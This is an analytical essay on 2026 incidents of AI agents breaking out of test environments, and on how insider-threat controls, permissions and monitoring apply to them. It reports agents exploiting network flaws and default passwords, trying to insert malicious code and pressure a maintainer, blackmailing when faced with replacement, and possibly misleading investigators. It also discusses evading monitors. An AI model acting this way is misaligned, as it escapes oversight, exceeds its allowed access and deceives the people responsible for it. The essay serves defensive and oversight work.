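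Agents were already looking for security gaps in 2019. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a prototype that the security company Horizon3.ai ran that year on a founder's home network. The agent found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. It then got out of the network through a misconfigured firewall. Changing the password and fixing the firewall would have stopped it.

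Snehal Antani, the company's chief executive, disagrees with the AI laboratories more about tone than about controls. He accuses them of "fear-mongering", but he also recommends treating agents like insider threats, with limited permissions and a log of everything they do.

Least privilege should come first, but it has limits. OpenAI had already restricted its agents to one network connection, and they gained further access by exploiting flaws in it. Green reports that OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine in July without patching a weeks-old flaw in its operating system. Better maintenance would therefore have helped, but no company can patch a flaw that nobody has discovered.

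The other limit is that some tasks require wide access. An agent that repairs outages must be able to restart servers and undo software releases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive.

Anthropic adds that failures have become less likely while the damage a failure could do has grown. If the chance of failure falls tenfold and the possible damage grows a hundredfold, the expected loss still rises tenfold. Since the company cannot remove the permissions, it has to rely on approval for irreversible steps, backups out of the agent's reach and monitoring. It then matters whether the agent will look for a way around these safeguards.

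#### Who gets the blame?

Talk of a model's intent can also draw attention away from the people who deployed it. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the summer's incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece, argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pursued the objectives they had been given and did not develop malicious intent.

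Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, also suspects a commercial motive. By publicising such flaws, developers can present themselves as responsible, and may encourage strict rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

These are good reasons to be suspicious of a company that blames its model, but identifying the source of harm does not settle who is responsible for it. A pharmacy whose employee steals drugs still has to explain why the cabinet was unlocked. A standard can call an action uninstructed and still hold the operator responsible for it.

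A standard should also assign particular duties to developers, deployers and users. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes agent security as a responsibility that all three share, but unless their duties are assigned, each can hold the other two responsible. The developer is best placed to test what a model tends to do when it meets an obstacle, and the deployer is best placed to decide which systems the model can reach.

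#### Words that an auditor can test

The objection to "rogue" is the strongest of the three, because the word alarms people but gives them no way to check whether it applies. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, worries that people who use the word misunderstand each other, and so overreact to some events and underreact to others. Sourbut instead distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration by an insider, and thinks only the first two have happened so far. An investigator can apply these categories without knowing an agent's motives.

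Loose language has misled researchers before. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Claims that apes had learned language collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues' modern example is the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind to get the worker's help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

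A standard could replace the loaded words with conduct that an auditor can observe:

| Word | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Rogue | Did the agent take a significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker directed? |
| Determined | After a refusal, did it try another route to the same result? |
| Evasive | Did it behave differently when the company switched the monitor off at random? |
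| Deceptive | Did its account of its work contradict a log that it could not edit? |

The check for deception would also catch an agent that hallucinates, but the direction of the errors can help show whether they are random. Random mistakes should sometimes make an agent's work look worse than it was. If nearly all the errors make the work look better, the company has a systematic problem, whether or not it should be called lying.

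### How far does the insider comparison go?

The EU code, OWASP's slides and Google DeepMind's roadmap all compare misbehaving models to insiders, but the main US guide to insider threats does not. CISA revised the guide in September 2026 for the first time since 2020, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the guide's material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. Rex Booth of SailPoint, which sells identity software, would extend the term "insider" to AI agents. Booth says it is very hard to distinguish malice from a mistake or a stolen account when legitimate credentials are in use.

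Limits on employees' access apply to agents almost unchanged. Monitoring does too, and it can be more thorough with agents because a company can record their every command without invading anyone's privacy. The volume of monitoring data is a problem with both employees and agents. Another executive in SecureWorld's report, Mika Aalto of Hoxhunt, compares finding a harmful insider to looking for "needles in boxes of needles", since nearly everyone under observation is doing authorised work.

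Separation of duties carries over to agents, except that the second approval should come from a person, or at least from a system that the first agent cannot contact. When a company requires two employees to approve a payment, it is counting on them not to collude. Thousands of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they worked together, so a second agent may offer little protection, particularly if it runs on the same model.

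Investigations raise a similar difficulty. Sabin reports that the outside researchers had six days to examine the Hugging Face incident and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. The researchers do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

Deterrence carries over badly from employees to agents. An employee may resist temptation for fear of losing a job or going to prison, but an agent has no wages or liberty to lose. A threat could even backfire, since the prospect of replacement was one of the pressures that preceded blackmail in *Agentic Misalignment*. Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, but this changes the model rather than giving a finished model a reason to behave.

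Vetting has a similar problem, because a background check assumes that people's pasts are a guide to fairly stable traits. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose behavior elsewhere can't be inferred from their willingness to betray friends on stage. A bad result in a contrived test may therefore exaggerate the danger, and a good result may be equally uninformative. Developers have an advantage over employers, though, because they can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times.

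The idea of an individual applies least well to AI agents. A company can remove a thief by dismissing them, but if it shuts down one agent, every other copy of the model keeps the same tendencies. Giving each agent its own account helps investigators trace what it did, but the company may still have to restrict all the copies.

### Containment and control

After the summer's break-ins, AI companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that this is not enough, because the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. Verma wrote the piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, on 3 December.

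A computer with no network connection can contain an agent that nobody is watching, so the first half of that last claim is too strong. But an agent has to connect to other systems to do most useful work, and containment no longer determines what it does with that connection.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) points out that the agents in AISI's cyber tests did not have to escape from their sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access. Their unsanctioned actions included trying to add malicious code to a public software project and campaigning to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The sandbox worked as designed, but the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

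The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, separates which systems an agent can access from what it may do in them. In its example, a gym agent had permission to call a reservation system, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular requester, action, resource and condition, and narrowing it whenever one agent delegates work to another. The gym agent could then change only its own user's booking.

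Tighter permissions do not solve Verma's problem of detection. Anthropic took seven months to find its earliest known break-in. A standard could require companies to measure this delay. In a drill, staff would have an agent carry out a harmless but forbidden action at a time unknown to the people on duty, and record how long those people took to notice and stop it. The measured delay would be a minimum, because an agent avoiding the monitor would take longer to catch.
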